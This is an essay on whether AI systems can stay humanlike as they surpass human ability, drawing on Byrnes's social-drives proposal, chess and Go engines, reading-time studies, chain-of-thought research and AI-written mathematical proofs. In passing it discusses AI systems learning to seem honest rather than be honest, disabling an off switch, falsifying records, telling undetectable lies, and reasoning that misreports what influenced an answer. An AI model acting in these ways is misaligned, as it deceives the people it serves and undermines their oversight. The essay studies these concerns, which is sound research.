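Developers could try to give a system the drives behind people's judgments, instead of teaching it how people judge cases. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) explores this for a hypothetical future AI that learns the way the human brain does. The AI's reward function, a part of its code, would determine which experiences it finds rewarding. Byrnes would base part of this function on two human drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. "Approval Reward" makes people enjoy the thought that someone they admire thinks well of them, and it eventually leads them to take pride in their own virtues.

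Drives can produce judgments about cases nobody has considered. Someone who has always seen bees as little machines may start to care about their welfare after reading an essay on it and noticing that her friends have begun to care. Her new concern comes from drives she already had, applied to something she has just learned. A system with similar drives would also react to new cases, so its developers would not have to choose one of the many functions that fit past human verdicts.

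The reaction might still be too narrow or too broad. A system whose sympathy is too narrow could treat people as people treat bacteria, and one whose sympathy is too broad could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes thinks that people recognize one another partly by innate responses to faces, speech and ways of moving. These responses work reliably for family members, but individuals and cultures differ over many intermediate cases, such as flies. The two drives also have to balance each other. Sympathy alone could lead a powerful system to strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip, since that would make them feel good. Byrnes relies on pride and respect for other people's wishes to prevent this.

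He would leave spite out of any copy of human nature, and he warns that the same drives may lead to different behavior in a system without a human body, culture or speed. As with the idealized human, the system's judgments would depend on which human traits were changed or left out.

These details matter a lot for honesty, for example. If developers train a system to want a particular person's approval, Byrnes expects it to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because the person's immediate reaction depends on how honest it seems. He would rather start with a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. He thinks these can grow, in people like himself, into pride in finding and sharing the truth, though he is still unsure how. He calls a truth-seeking AI of this kind his favorite plan, although he expects the plan to fail.

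### Motives that nobody has tested

Human honesty developed among people who could catch one another lying. No one has ever had so much more knowledge or power than everyone else that their lies were practically impossible to expose. Ordinary human behavior may therefore be a poor guide to how a superintelligent system with human motives would act.

Byrnes presents this objection in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent system could think of lies that nobody would discover, and then nothing would hold it back. The optimist answers that fear of discovery can't be the whole explanation. Byrnes dreads being caught even in a lie the listener would hardly mind. Yet when he is confident he is right, he disagrees with people openly, even though he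 knows it will annoy them. He mainly wants to be honest and correct. People also care how Jesus or a cartoon character would see them, and they don't try to manipulate the cartoon character into liking them.

The pessimist adds that people with unchecked power tend to start behaving badly. The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew stayed sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

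The evidence for this is thin. It consists mainly of one researcher's introspection and the example of one politician, who still had colleagues, voters and neighboring countries to consider. Everyday life offers more cases on a small scale, such as people who return a lost wallet when nobody is watching. But they too have spent their lives among equals. No one knows whether the habit would last without that, and there may be no fact about whether it would, as with Caesar's choice of weapons.

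The objection is strong against any prediction about what people would do with such power, including Cohen and Hutter's prediction that very few would accept human extinction. It is much weaker against using human judgments as a standard. Even if everyone would lie once they were powerful enough, their false statements would still be lies. So people can tell developers what an honest superintelligent system would do, but they can't show that a humanlike one would do it. Confidence that a humanlike system would be honest has to come from how developers train and test it.

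### Where plain lying stops being plain

People can judge conduct most clearly when they can describe it without understanding the problem the system is working on. If a system reports a number it believes to be false, falsifies a patient's record, or disables its off switch after being told to leave it alone, nobody has to follow its reasoning to know that it has done wrong. Many of the most dangerous things a system could do are of this kind.

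But a lie is plain only if people could understand what the system believes. The owners of the vault understand what it means for the diamond to be there. Suppose instead that a system explains a disease by a quantity for which people have no word, and that the closest English sentence, "the drug reduces inflammation", is right for most patients and wrong for a few. Teachers simplify in a similar way when they tell children that electrons circle the nucleus like planets. Most people would accept such a simplification if the speaker called it one and corrected it wherever it mattered to the listener. The system could do the same and tell each patient whether the sentence holds for her. But if an accurate account would take a thousand pages, the system has to decide what to leave out, and the choice may affect what the patient does. It faces the same difficulty when it chooses whether to mention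 the extra months or the side effects first.

Developers can't avoid this by fixing the concept of honesty in advance. Byrnes describes a dilemma for developers whose system learns from labels such as "honest" and "dishonest". If they keep supplying new labels, they will eventually have to label cases involving unfamiliar technology, and their labels will no longer match what they intended. If they stop, the system will keep learning, and its new understanding of the world may change what the old labels mean to it. He leans toward continuing to update, partly because human societies already do. People would then still supply the labels, but years of conversation with the system may have changed their idea of honesty.

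## Human style at superhuman strength in chess and Go

Another reply to the missing-behavior argument is that a system can be better than any human and still act in a human style. Chess and Go are good places to test this. Chess skill, unlike honesty, is measured by ratings, and websites keep records of many millions of human games, so researchers can check separately whether a program is stronger than people and whether it plays like them.

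Chess players differ in style. Some attack whenever they can, while others trade pieces and carefully preserve a small advantage. A program that played in the second style, with far fewer mistakes than any grandmaster, might still seem to spectators like a familiar kind of player.

Board games are easier for the defender than the hardest inputs considered so far. Nobody can read ten billion words of hospital records, but anyone who knows the rules can choose a move in any chess position. The human response exists even where it is poor. Write h(a | s, r) for the probability that a person with rating r plays move a in position s. These probabilities exist for every position, but only for ratings that people have reached. The style reply needs either a value of h for some higher rating or a feature of human play that stays the same as ratings rise. (On the usual Elo scale, a player who is 200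 points ahead should score about 75%.)

### A self-taught Go player and a human-trained one

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

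The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a database of human games. It predicted expert moves and the winners of professional games more accurately than the self-taught network did. It was also the stronger player at first, but the self-taught network defeated it within 24 hours of training.

Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". Its lower accuracy at predicting professionals' moves does not establish this. If professionals choose an inferior move in a third of positions, a perfect player who shared their tastes would still disagree with them in that third. What the program learned, and in what order, is better evidence. It rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. Ladders, which are long capturing sequences,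 are among the first things beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

A program that starts from human games can still become superhuman. AlphaGo Master used much the same method as AlphaGo Zero but also trained on human games, and it beat the strongest professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero then beat Master by 89 games to 11. Starting from human games doesn't guarantee, however, that a program's play stays human as it improves.

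### Models that predict human moves

A human policy model gives the probability of each move a person might make. The Maia models do this for chess, using games from Lichess. The first Maia, in 2020, was a family of nine networks, each trained on games by players in one rating range between 1100 and 1900. Maia-2 combined them into one network that takes the players' ratings as an input. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), Maia-2 sorts players into 11 categories, and the highest contains everyone rated 2000 or more, so a good club player and the world champion get the same label.

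*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicts a player's move from the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings. The researchers trained it on blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes, and gave every skill level equal weight. Its top prediction matched the player's move in 57.1% of 884,049 test positions, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia models. No model could come close to 100%, because people choose different moves in the same position. If 60 players in 100 would take a pawn and 40 would castle, the best possible prediction is right 60% of the time.

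The same architecture added more than 100 Elo points to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine. An engine can therefore share its design with a model of human play, and the difference between them comes mainly from whether they train on human games or the engine's own.

Maia-3 represents a rating r by blending two learned vectors, a weak one for rating 0 and a strong one for rating 5000:

e(r) = (1 − r/5000) · e_weak + (r/5000) · e_strong

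If a user enters a rating of 4500, Maia-3 will return move probabilities, although no human has ever played at that level. The formula still gives a value for h, but there is no human play for that value to match.

Even within the human range, a position and a rating don't fully determine what people do. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, measured how far each human move fell below an engine's best move, in hundredths of a pawn. The average loss was 60 when players had plenty of time and 136 when they had less than 5% of it left. A model without clock data played too well when time was short, with an average loss about 15 lower than people's. In these low-time positions, people blundered on 11.6% of moves and a model with clock data blundered on 11.4%. When the researchers changed the clock data to show plenty of time, that model's blunder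 rate on the same positions fell to 9.0%.

A faithful model of human play has to blunder as often as people do, and at the same moments. A superhuman player can't do that and stay superhuman, so its human style would have to leave out the blunders.

### Joining a human model to a search

Chess engines get much of their strength from search, trying out continuations before choosing a move. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) added a small search to Allie, a network trained on 91 million human games. Allie predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it and who will win. The search uses the predicted moves and results, and it runs longer where Allie predicts a person would think longer, averaging 50 trials per move.

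In searches of this kind, each trial explores the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result found so far (from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win), P is the human model's probability for the move, N is the number of trials so far, n is how many of them went to this move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that people like. Suppose c is 1.5 and 40 of the first 100 trials went to a move that people choose 40% of the time. Its bonus has fallen to about 0.15. A move that people choose 1% of the time, and that the search has not yet tried, now has the same bonus, so it is about to get its first trial. After a million trials shared out in proportion to human preference, both bonuses would be about 0.0015, and the estimated results would decide almost everything. A short search therefore stays close to human habits, and a long one can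 leave them behind.

In a study of 7,483 games against 2,412 people, a short search raised Allie's performance rating against opponents rated about 2500 from 2136 to 2528. Allie matched human moves about equally often, 55.9% of the time with search and 55.7% without. At ratings above 2300, search made its predictions more accurate, probably because strong players search too. One opponent praised Allie for making human mistakes, although all the players knew they were playing a program.

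This is good evidence that a model can become stronger and more humanlike at the same time, but all of it comes from within the human range of strength. Zhang and colleagues call 2500 grandmaster level, but *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) puts the median grandmaster's blitz rating on Lichess at 2730, so many people could still beat Allie.

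In another experiment, search had nearly the opposite effect. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 famous players, including Fischer, Karpov and Kasparov, in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*. The adapted models matched the players' moves 45.5% of the time, but adding a search of 100 trials reduced this to 26.3%. The researchers argue that matching single moves is a poor test of style. They also compared the overall distributions of moves, using a bounded relative of the KL divergence that is 0 for identical distributions. Search reduced the average divergence between the models and the players from 0.141 to 0.101.

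If this is right, a program can copy a player's style better while copying fewer of their moves, which is what the style reply needs. But the measure is coarse, since it compresses each move into one of 225 cells, and the researchers warn that search may lower the score merely by smoothing the distribution. Each record also combines the board before the move with the board after it, and the board before comes from the player's own game, so even a program that moved at random would share that half. Two sets of games by the same player differed by 0.046 on average, and the two most similar players differed by 0.101. On average, the models with search were about as far from their players as those two players were from each other.

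In Go, the engine KataGo goes further than Allie because it can blend a network that imitates humans into a superhuman search. This blend is meant to play in a human style, but that aim doesn't show that it does. The most detailed recent test of human models with strong engines measures only how well they predict people.

### Where the strongest humans run out

Carlson (2026) ran that test in *Matilda*, a single-author preprint. Carlson keeps Maia-3 fixed and takes its 16 most probable moves in a position. Stockfish, a superhuman engine, evaluates each move. A small network then compares the 16 and raises or lowers their probabilities. Before training, the network makes no changes, so the system starts out identical to Maia-3. Training rewards the network only for giving a higher probability to the move the person played, so it has to learn when strong players will judge moves as Stockfish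 does.

Carlson scores predictions by log-loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to the human's move. Matilda reduced Maia-3's log-loss by the following amounts:

| Player's rating | Decisions tested | Reduction in log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 723,280 | 0.5% |
| 2600–2700 | 283,467 | 0.6% |
| 2700–2800 | 113,470 | 0.6% |
| 2800–2900 | 313,492 | 4.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 89,426 | 11.9% |
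| 3000 and above | 36,650 | 21.9% |

In the top band, log-loss fell from 1.165 to 0.910, so the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the human's moves rose from 31% to 40%. Some of this gain came from slower games, which Maia-3 never trained on. In blitz alone, log-loss fell by 18.5%.

The jump at 2800 is partly due to the design. Carlson supplied Stockfish's evaluations for every decision at 2800 or above, but below that only for the small minority of games that were slower. The small gains in the lower bands therefore don't show that engine evaluations would help little there. The rise from 4.3% to 21.9% is more informative, because all those decisions had evaluations. In a smaller experiment, Carlson trained two versions that differed only in whether they received the evaluations. The version with evaluations did better by 2.3%, 5.1% and 9.6% in the top three bands.

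The improvement came from positions where people chose the engine's move. At ratings of 2800 and above, Matilda's log-loss was 34.5% lower than Maia-3's when the person played Stockfish's choice, and 3.8% higher when they did not. The evaluations helped most when the move Maia-3 rated most likely lost at least a pawn's worth of advantage and the person played Stockfish's move instead. The best human players evidently avoid some natural-looking mistakes by calculating, and a model of what usually looks natural to people doesn't capture this.

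As players get stronger, engines predict their moves better. Personal style may also matter less. Carlson represented each player's habits with a short vector of learned numbers. Using these vectors reduced log-loss by 1.4% for players rated 1000–1250 but by only 0.3% for those rated 2250–2500. The reduction rose to between 1.1% and 1.5% among grandmasters, but Carlson thinks part of this reflects differences in skill within a rating band.

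The people whose moves define human play also become scarce. Only 105 verified humans remain in the test band above 3000, and the ten most active supply 39% of the decisions. Magnus Carlsen is unusual even among them. An earlier version of Matilda, trained on plenty of grandmaster games, predicted his moves 5.4% worse than Maia-3 did. It did better than Maia-3 only after further training on players above 3000, by 6.2% on the 373 moves tested.

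Carlson had to remove between 76% and 98% of the data in this band because it came from accounts that Lichess had labeled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules. Some cheats may remain. Carlson found that an engine predicts the remaining players' moves very well, which is also what he would find if they were secretly copying an engine. He also found a smaller effect of the same kind in Go, using KataGo's human-imitation network in place of Maia-3. An engine's evaluations improved predictions by 1.8% for professionals in 2014–15, before programs could beat the best of them. Human calculation can therefore produce such an effect without cheating, though it may not account for all of the effect in chess.

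Maia-3 has a related problem, because its training puts all games above 2600 in one group and gives that group no more weight than an ordinary 100-point band. When Carlson raised the rating input to 3200 in one middlegame position, the probability of the most likely move fell from 65% to 27%. He thinks the training data cannot support such a large change. More games by a few dozen people would ease the shortage of evidence at 3200, but no human plays at 4500, so there are no human games to add. Carlson's test can't be used at 4500 either, because it scores the probability of a move that a person actually made.

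### An engine that picks the best human move

One could also use Matilda's parts to build an engine in which Maia-3 lists the moves a human might consider and Stockfish plays the best one. A defender could say that this engine plays superhuman chess in a human style, because every move is one a person might have played.

How human the moves are depends on the length of the list. A list of 16 includes 99.7% of the moves played by people rated 3000 or above, but it also includes around half of all legal moves, since a typical position has only about 30. Among all players above 2500, the moves that Maia-3 ranked sixth to sixteenth made up 4.6% of human choices, or about 0.4% each. People would rarely seriously consider such a move. The first five cover 95% of what people played, so a list of five would be a better filter, though it would exclude the best move more often. Carlson had Stockfish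 examine only the 16 candidates, so his results do not show how often the best move is one that hardly any human would think of.

Even if the list is short and every move on it is ordinary, the engine's games would still be unlike human games. In Carlson's smaller experiment, people rated 2800 or above played the candidate Stockfish rated highest about 49% of the time. If each move were an independent one-half chance, a person would choose the top candidate 40 times in a row about once in a trillion games. The true chance is higher, because many moves are obvious, but it is still small. The new engine would do it in every game. Its KL divergence from the human player is only ln 2 per move, or about 0.69, but over 40 moves it adds up to about 28. A game can therefore be too good for a person without containing a single strange move, which is why human policy models can help catch cheats.

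As in the long mathematical proof, the individual steps are ordinary and the inhuman part is how they are selected. In chess, being stronger means selecting better moves. A player who chose good moves only as often as a 2800-rated human does would be rated about 2800. To beat everyone, a program must find good moves more often than anyone does, so its moves cannot have the human distribution. Better imitation of people would not remove this conflict between human style and superhuman strength. *Three-Body Alignment* (Chua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in language models, where steering the models toward grandmasters' reasoning made them more humanlike but reduced their tactical performance.

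A more modest version of the style reply still holds. In many positions several moves are about equally good, and a program could always choose the one people prefer while losing almost no strength. This choice is well defined because people have preferences in every position, including those that only a superhuman player would reach. Such a program could be recognizably cautious or aggressive, or could favor the openings that a certain grandmaster likes.

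But this kind of style gives little help with the moves that win games. Maia-3's top-ranked move was a serious mistake in only about 5% of the decisions at 2800 and above, yet one such mistake can lose the game. A spectator who knew the program's style could predict most of its moves and still be surprised by the few that mattered. This is hardly a defect in a sparring partner, but someone who hopes to trust a system because it is humanlike would be surprised where trust matters most.

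### When people learn from the engine

People study engines and change how they play, although the comparison so far has treated human play as fixed. The corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero preferred were inhuman when it found them, but would have become human moves once a professional began to use them. KataGo's human-imitation network allows for this by letting users specify the year in which a professional is supposed to be playing, so a move can be humanlike for 2023 but not for 2014.

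Carlson compared professional Go games from 2014–15 with games from 2025, using a small version of KataGo to evaluate the moves. By his counts, professionals played the engine's first choice in about 33% of the earlier decisions and 36% of the later ones. The human-imitation network's accuracy at predicting their moves also rose, from 52.1% to 55.5%. One would expect both increases if professionals had learned from the same programs, but the increases are small, and the two sets of games had different players.

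Carlson emphasizes that the engine's evaluations improved predictions by similar amounts, 1.8% for the earlier professionals and 2.2% for the later ones, a difference that could be chance. He concludes that professionals already agreed with engines through their own calculation, and were not just repeating moves they had memorized. This is a reasonable conclusion about calculation, but the result does not show that people learned little from engines. The human-imitation network's predictions already took the era into account, so they could have included whatever professionals had picked up by 2023. That learning would then not have increased the improvement from adding the evaluations.

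Engines give a move and a number but no reason. On broadcasts, human commentators often supply the reason. Chua and colleagues compared such commentary with grandmasters' own explanations and with those of language models. When the researchers mapped the texts by meaning, the three kinds formed separate clusters. In one endgame, the engine-assisted commentator, the grandmaster and the language model each recommended a different move. Some of the separation may come from differences in how the three sources talk, but people explaining an engine's choices evidently sound somewhat different from people explaining their own.

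Other researchers want to extract the reasons for an engine's moves. Bhaskar and colleagues cite work that found chess concepts inside AlphaZero, the program that extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess. Their system, QUEEN, connects a strong chess network to a language model that explains its moves in English. They estimate its rating at 2697, far above the ratings of the general-purpose language models they tested. They judged its explanations by its playing strength, its success at puzzles and the opinions of other language models, so it is still unclear whether players learn anything from them.

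If such explanations teach people, some superhuman moves will become human ones, as forcing did in set theory once mathematicians understood what it was for. This helps the defender a little, because people may come to understand moves that are inhuman today. It also weakens humanlikeness as a safeguard. Suppose an engine favors a sacrifice that no human would play, and after ten years of studying its games most grandmasters play it too. The engine would then score as more humanlike on any test that compares it with current players, although its play had not changed. Developers could avoid this by comparing it with players from a fixed year, but they would have to decide which year's players to use as the human standard.

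## Whether language models stay humanlike as they pass human ability

Strength and resemblance to people are harder to measure separately in language models than in chess. A good test of whether resemblance falls as ability passes the human level would need models of several strengths, people working on the same material, and a measure of resemblance that is distinct from skill. Studies of word prediction and reading come closest to meeting these requirements. In mathematics, where recent gains are most dramatic, the evidence is mainly comments from experts who tried to read the models' proofs.

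### Guessing the next word

Language models passed people early at the task they are trained on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess each token of web pages before seeing it. They averaged 29% correct across 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 got 56% right on the same dataset. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

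Part of the gap may come from the tokens, since people are not used to guessing fragments of words. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, a 2024 paper on what such training can and cannot teach, adds that some of the models' advantage may come from storing more general knowledge than a person can.

A single best guess doesn't show how confident a person is, so a second experiment estimated probabilities. Because nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 possible tokens, 54 people saw a passage with two candidate tokens, one real and one from a small model, and judged how likely each was to be the real one. If a person considers each token x to be r(x) times as likely as the real one, the probability they give the real one is 1/Σr(x), because probabilities add up to 1. The researchers estimated this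 sum from a few likely candidates. People again did worse than small models, though Shlegeris and colleagues think this is partly because people are bad at stating calibrated probabilities.

In both experiments, people and models did the same task, and the researchers compared their accuracy but not how often they gave the same answer. Accuracy does limit how often a model and a person can agree. If the model is right on a share a of the tokens and the person on a smaller share b, they must differ on at least a − b of them. GPT-3 was right on 56% of tokens and the average participant on 29%, so they could agree on at most 73%. This limit falls as the model improves, as a similar limit does in chess. The actual agreement could be far below the limit.

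The result also depends on which person we compare the model with. GPT-3 predicted the words of each web page's writer better than other people could, so in this sense it was closer to the writer than the readers were. Yet people still wrote more coherently than GPT-2, even though models of its kind beat them at prediction. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. This is close to Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting text and producing it.

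### How long people look at a word

People also show what they expect without guessing, because they linger on words that surprise them. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in its context:

surprisal = −log₂ p

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reviews a study of more than 2.2 million data points, which found that reading time rises roughly linearly with surprisal.

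To score a model, researchers first predict reading times from simple facts such as a word's length, frequency and position. They then add the model's surprisal and measure how much more probable this makes the recorded times. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) does this on held-out data. The score compares patterns of difficulty, which reflect how people process text, rather than answers or style. People and models get the same passages, but the people are reading, not trying to predict.

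Early studies found that language models that predicted text better also fitted human reading times better, but the trend then reversed. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) reviews a 2023 finding by Oh and Schuler that the fit improves until a model has trained on about two billion words and then gets steadily worse. The models trained on 300 billion tokens, so they fitted human readers best after less than 1% of their training. Larger models also fit worse than smaller ones of the same family. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the same pattern for brain scans.

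Rare words explain part of the decline. Suppose a small model gives the word "sepal" a probability of 1 in 4,096, or 12 bits, in a botany passage, and a large model trained on thousands of botany pages gives it 1 in 64, or 6 bits. If each bit adds four milliseconds to reading time, the small model predicts a delay of 48 milliseconds and the large one 24. Most readers seldom see the word, so the small model's prediction is probably closer to their actual delay. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) describes a related bias, in which larger models predict too little reading time for names and too much for function words such as "of".

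Michaelov and Levy propose a more general explanation, that reading times mostly reflect how common a word is and which word came just before it. A reader's eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and the brain has to start planning that movement even earlier. By then the reader has had at most about 450 milliseconds since first looking at the previous word, which is too little time to work out fully what the sentence means so far.

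They tested this on an eye-tracking collection with data from 470 participants and 55 passages. Counts of single words and word pairs correlated with reading times better than counts of longer sequences did. The correlation for these simple counts did not fall when they came from larger collections of text, so more data does not by itself make predictions less human. The researchers then followed ten models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion weights, through their training. In almost all cases, a model's surprisal matched reading times best when it most resembled the simple counts.

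These experiments are the best evidence that a language model can become less humanlike as it becomes more capable. They include human data, many models and a measure of human likeness that is separate from skill. But they compare the models with people's reading times, not with people's own guesses at upcoming words, so they do not show that the decline in likeness begins where models pass people. The models might have started to diverge from readers while they were still worse than people at predicting words, or well after they had become better.

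The likeness to readers that the models lose is also limited. A table of word pairs can track how long people look at words, but it understands nothing and could not write a paragraph. People who want an AI system to generalize like a human want it to share more than a reader's first half-second of expectation. The models are trained to predict what writers write, and nothing in that training rewards them for matching where readers slow down. Developers who wanted a model of readers could train one on reading times, as the Maia researchers trained theirs on human chess moves.

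A large model may even contain a stage that is more humanlike than its final output. Language models process text in a series of layers, and researchers can read a provisional prediction from each one. *The Depth of a Prediction* describes a study of 30 models, *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), in which the middle layers fitted human reading times better than the last layer did. Quicker measures of reading matched earlier layers. However, the researchers chose the best layer for each dataset and scored it on the same data, which favors layers that fit by chance.

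Giving a model a human limitation does not reliably make its behavior humanlike again. Michaelov and Levy cite several studies in which a shorter memory improved models' fit to human reading times. But in *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025), models with a fading memory of earlier words learned language better but predicted reading times worse. The reading times came from 181 people reading stories and ten people reading newspaper articles.

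### Reasoning on the way to an answer

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. These rewards do not depend on whether the reasoning is readable. Carlsmith's transcript repeats the phrase "they parted illusions", which suggests that some of the reasoning does become strange, but one transcript cannot show how common this is or whether it gets worse as models improve.

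Researchers have more often tested whether the written steps lead to the answer. *TRACE* (2026) summarizes several of these tests. A model's explanation can misreport what influenced its answer. The answer can also stay the same when researchers cut the reasoning short or corrupt it, much as in the test of deleting a patient's allergy. Models trained by reinforcement learning disclosed using a hint in only a minority of cases.

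These results concern reasoning steps, but *TRACE* describes no comparison with people doing the same task. People also misreport their reasons, and a doctor who has already decided on a drug would prescribe the same one even if she lost half her notes. Researchers would have to give people the same hints and see how often they mention them to find out whether the models are less humanlike. They would also need to repeat the comparison at several stages of training to see whether reinforcement makes a difference.

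*TRACE* also cites work suggesting that reinforcement may mostly make a model favor lines of reasoning it could already produce. If so, the model might still use steps it learned from human text but choose among them in a less human way, like the chess engine that always picks the best of several ordinary moves. However, researchers dispute how much reinforcement adds, and the model's existing lines of reasoning may not have been human to begin with.

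### Proofs that experts struggle to read

Mathematics benchmarks usually grade answers. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems from the research organization Epoch AI, checks only the final answer, so even a perfect score on Tier 4, its hardest level, would not show whether a model had reasoned like a mathematician. Written proofs provide more material to compare with a mathematician's reasoning.

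In September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, with a proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Mathematicians had worked on the question for decades. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), some 10,000 copies of a model worked for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is nearly 100 billion words, or about 80 careers of full-time reading. Nobody can read all the steps that led to the proof, so mathematicians can judge only the resulting 166-page paper.

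Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the proof was "not written for humans". He complained that it does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how the ideas fit together. The student had the same trouble with step 4,217 of her long proof. Gómez-Serrano thought the proof he criticized could still help the field after serious rewriting, which suggests that he did not consider its ideas permanently beyond human understanding.

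Bad writing is weak evidence of inhuman thinking, especially when the writers are in a hurry. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, called OpenAI's paper terribly written. But he said that his and Alpöge's papers, which were rushed and heavily influenced by AI, were not very well written either, although the introduction at least contained the key ideas.

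The two teams' mathematics was not independent enough for a good comparison. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that OpenAI used the same broad approach as Buckmaster and Alpöge, which might suggest that the model reasoned as humans do. But Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted, while OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers also passed key ideas between groups of agents. It is therefore hard to tell which choices were the model's and which were people's.

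Mathematicians nevertheless believe the result, because OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written argument. Checking the code therefore does not verify the written proof, which people have been struggling to read. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

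On October 6, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, from an attempt at about 4,000 problems. In Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that one of the results would have won a human an instant Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. He is judging the result itself, not whether it resembles human work. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that an unnamed senior mathematician found the paper on one of his favorite problems so unintelligible that, as an editor, he would have rejected it.

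Only about 300 of the results have Lean versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, and some readers found nonsensical explanations or results that others had already proved. OpenAI has corrected or withdrawn several papers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company acknowledges that proofs without a formal check may contain errors. OpenAI published summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but a summary can be readable even if the reasoning was not.

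Mathematicians can be confident that a proof is correct before they fully understand it. In November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in computer code. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), he chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps that he does not yet fully understand. He expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. James Maynard of Oxford was 98% or 99% certain that the proof was correct, although nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the code states the hypothesis correctly.

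These reports don't establish that models became less humanlike as they grew stronger, because the mathematicians were judging different kinds of output. According to Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, mathematicians questioning OpenAI's o4-mini in conversation at a 2025 meeting were amazed by how much it sounded like one of them. A year later, experts could hardly read the papers much stronger models were producing, but these were long manuscripts that OpenAI had released quickly. Not all manuscripts show a model's own style, either, because people prepared the papers for ten earlier results together with the model, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Sounding like a mathematician is also a matter of style, which Terence Tao warns is no longer a sign that the argument is good.

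OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes ten research problems that experts had already solved when OpenAI tried a model on them. Researchers could make a better comparison by giving such problems to models of increasing strength, editing the human and machine proofs to the same standard, and asking other experts to identify the human ones and explain how they could tell. This would compare the steps and concepts that people and models use on the same problems, as well as their answers. If nobody had solved a problem, experts could still say whether they understood a machine's proof, but they would have no human proof to compare it with.

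## How capable a system bounded by human imitation can be

An imitation-bounded system is meant to stay safe by never going beyond what imitation of humans supports. Its ceiling depends on whether it imitates one person, a crowd or the way a person reasons, and on whether developers run it faster or in many copies. A system that could only imitate existing human solutions would seem limited to human ability, and so unable to produce a proof that no human has found.

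In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) stated the classic limit that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. They added that imitators that do surpass people typically do so by carrying out human sequences of actions faster and more reliably. Reliability alone can take a system past human ability, because a person's rare slips add up over long tasks such as long sums. Leike and colleagues still thought imitation was unlikely to compete with other training methods in the long run, though imitators might serve as research assistants in the meantime.

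*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) explains that imitation has a ceiling because an imitator's only measure of success is its resemblance to the expert. It therefore learns the expert's mistakes too, and nothing in its training corrects them. The paper's own system can surpass a flawed expert, but only because it also tries actions itself and is rewarded for the results.

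### When a vote beats the voters

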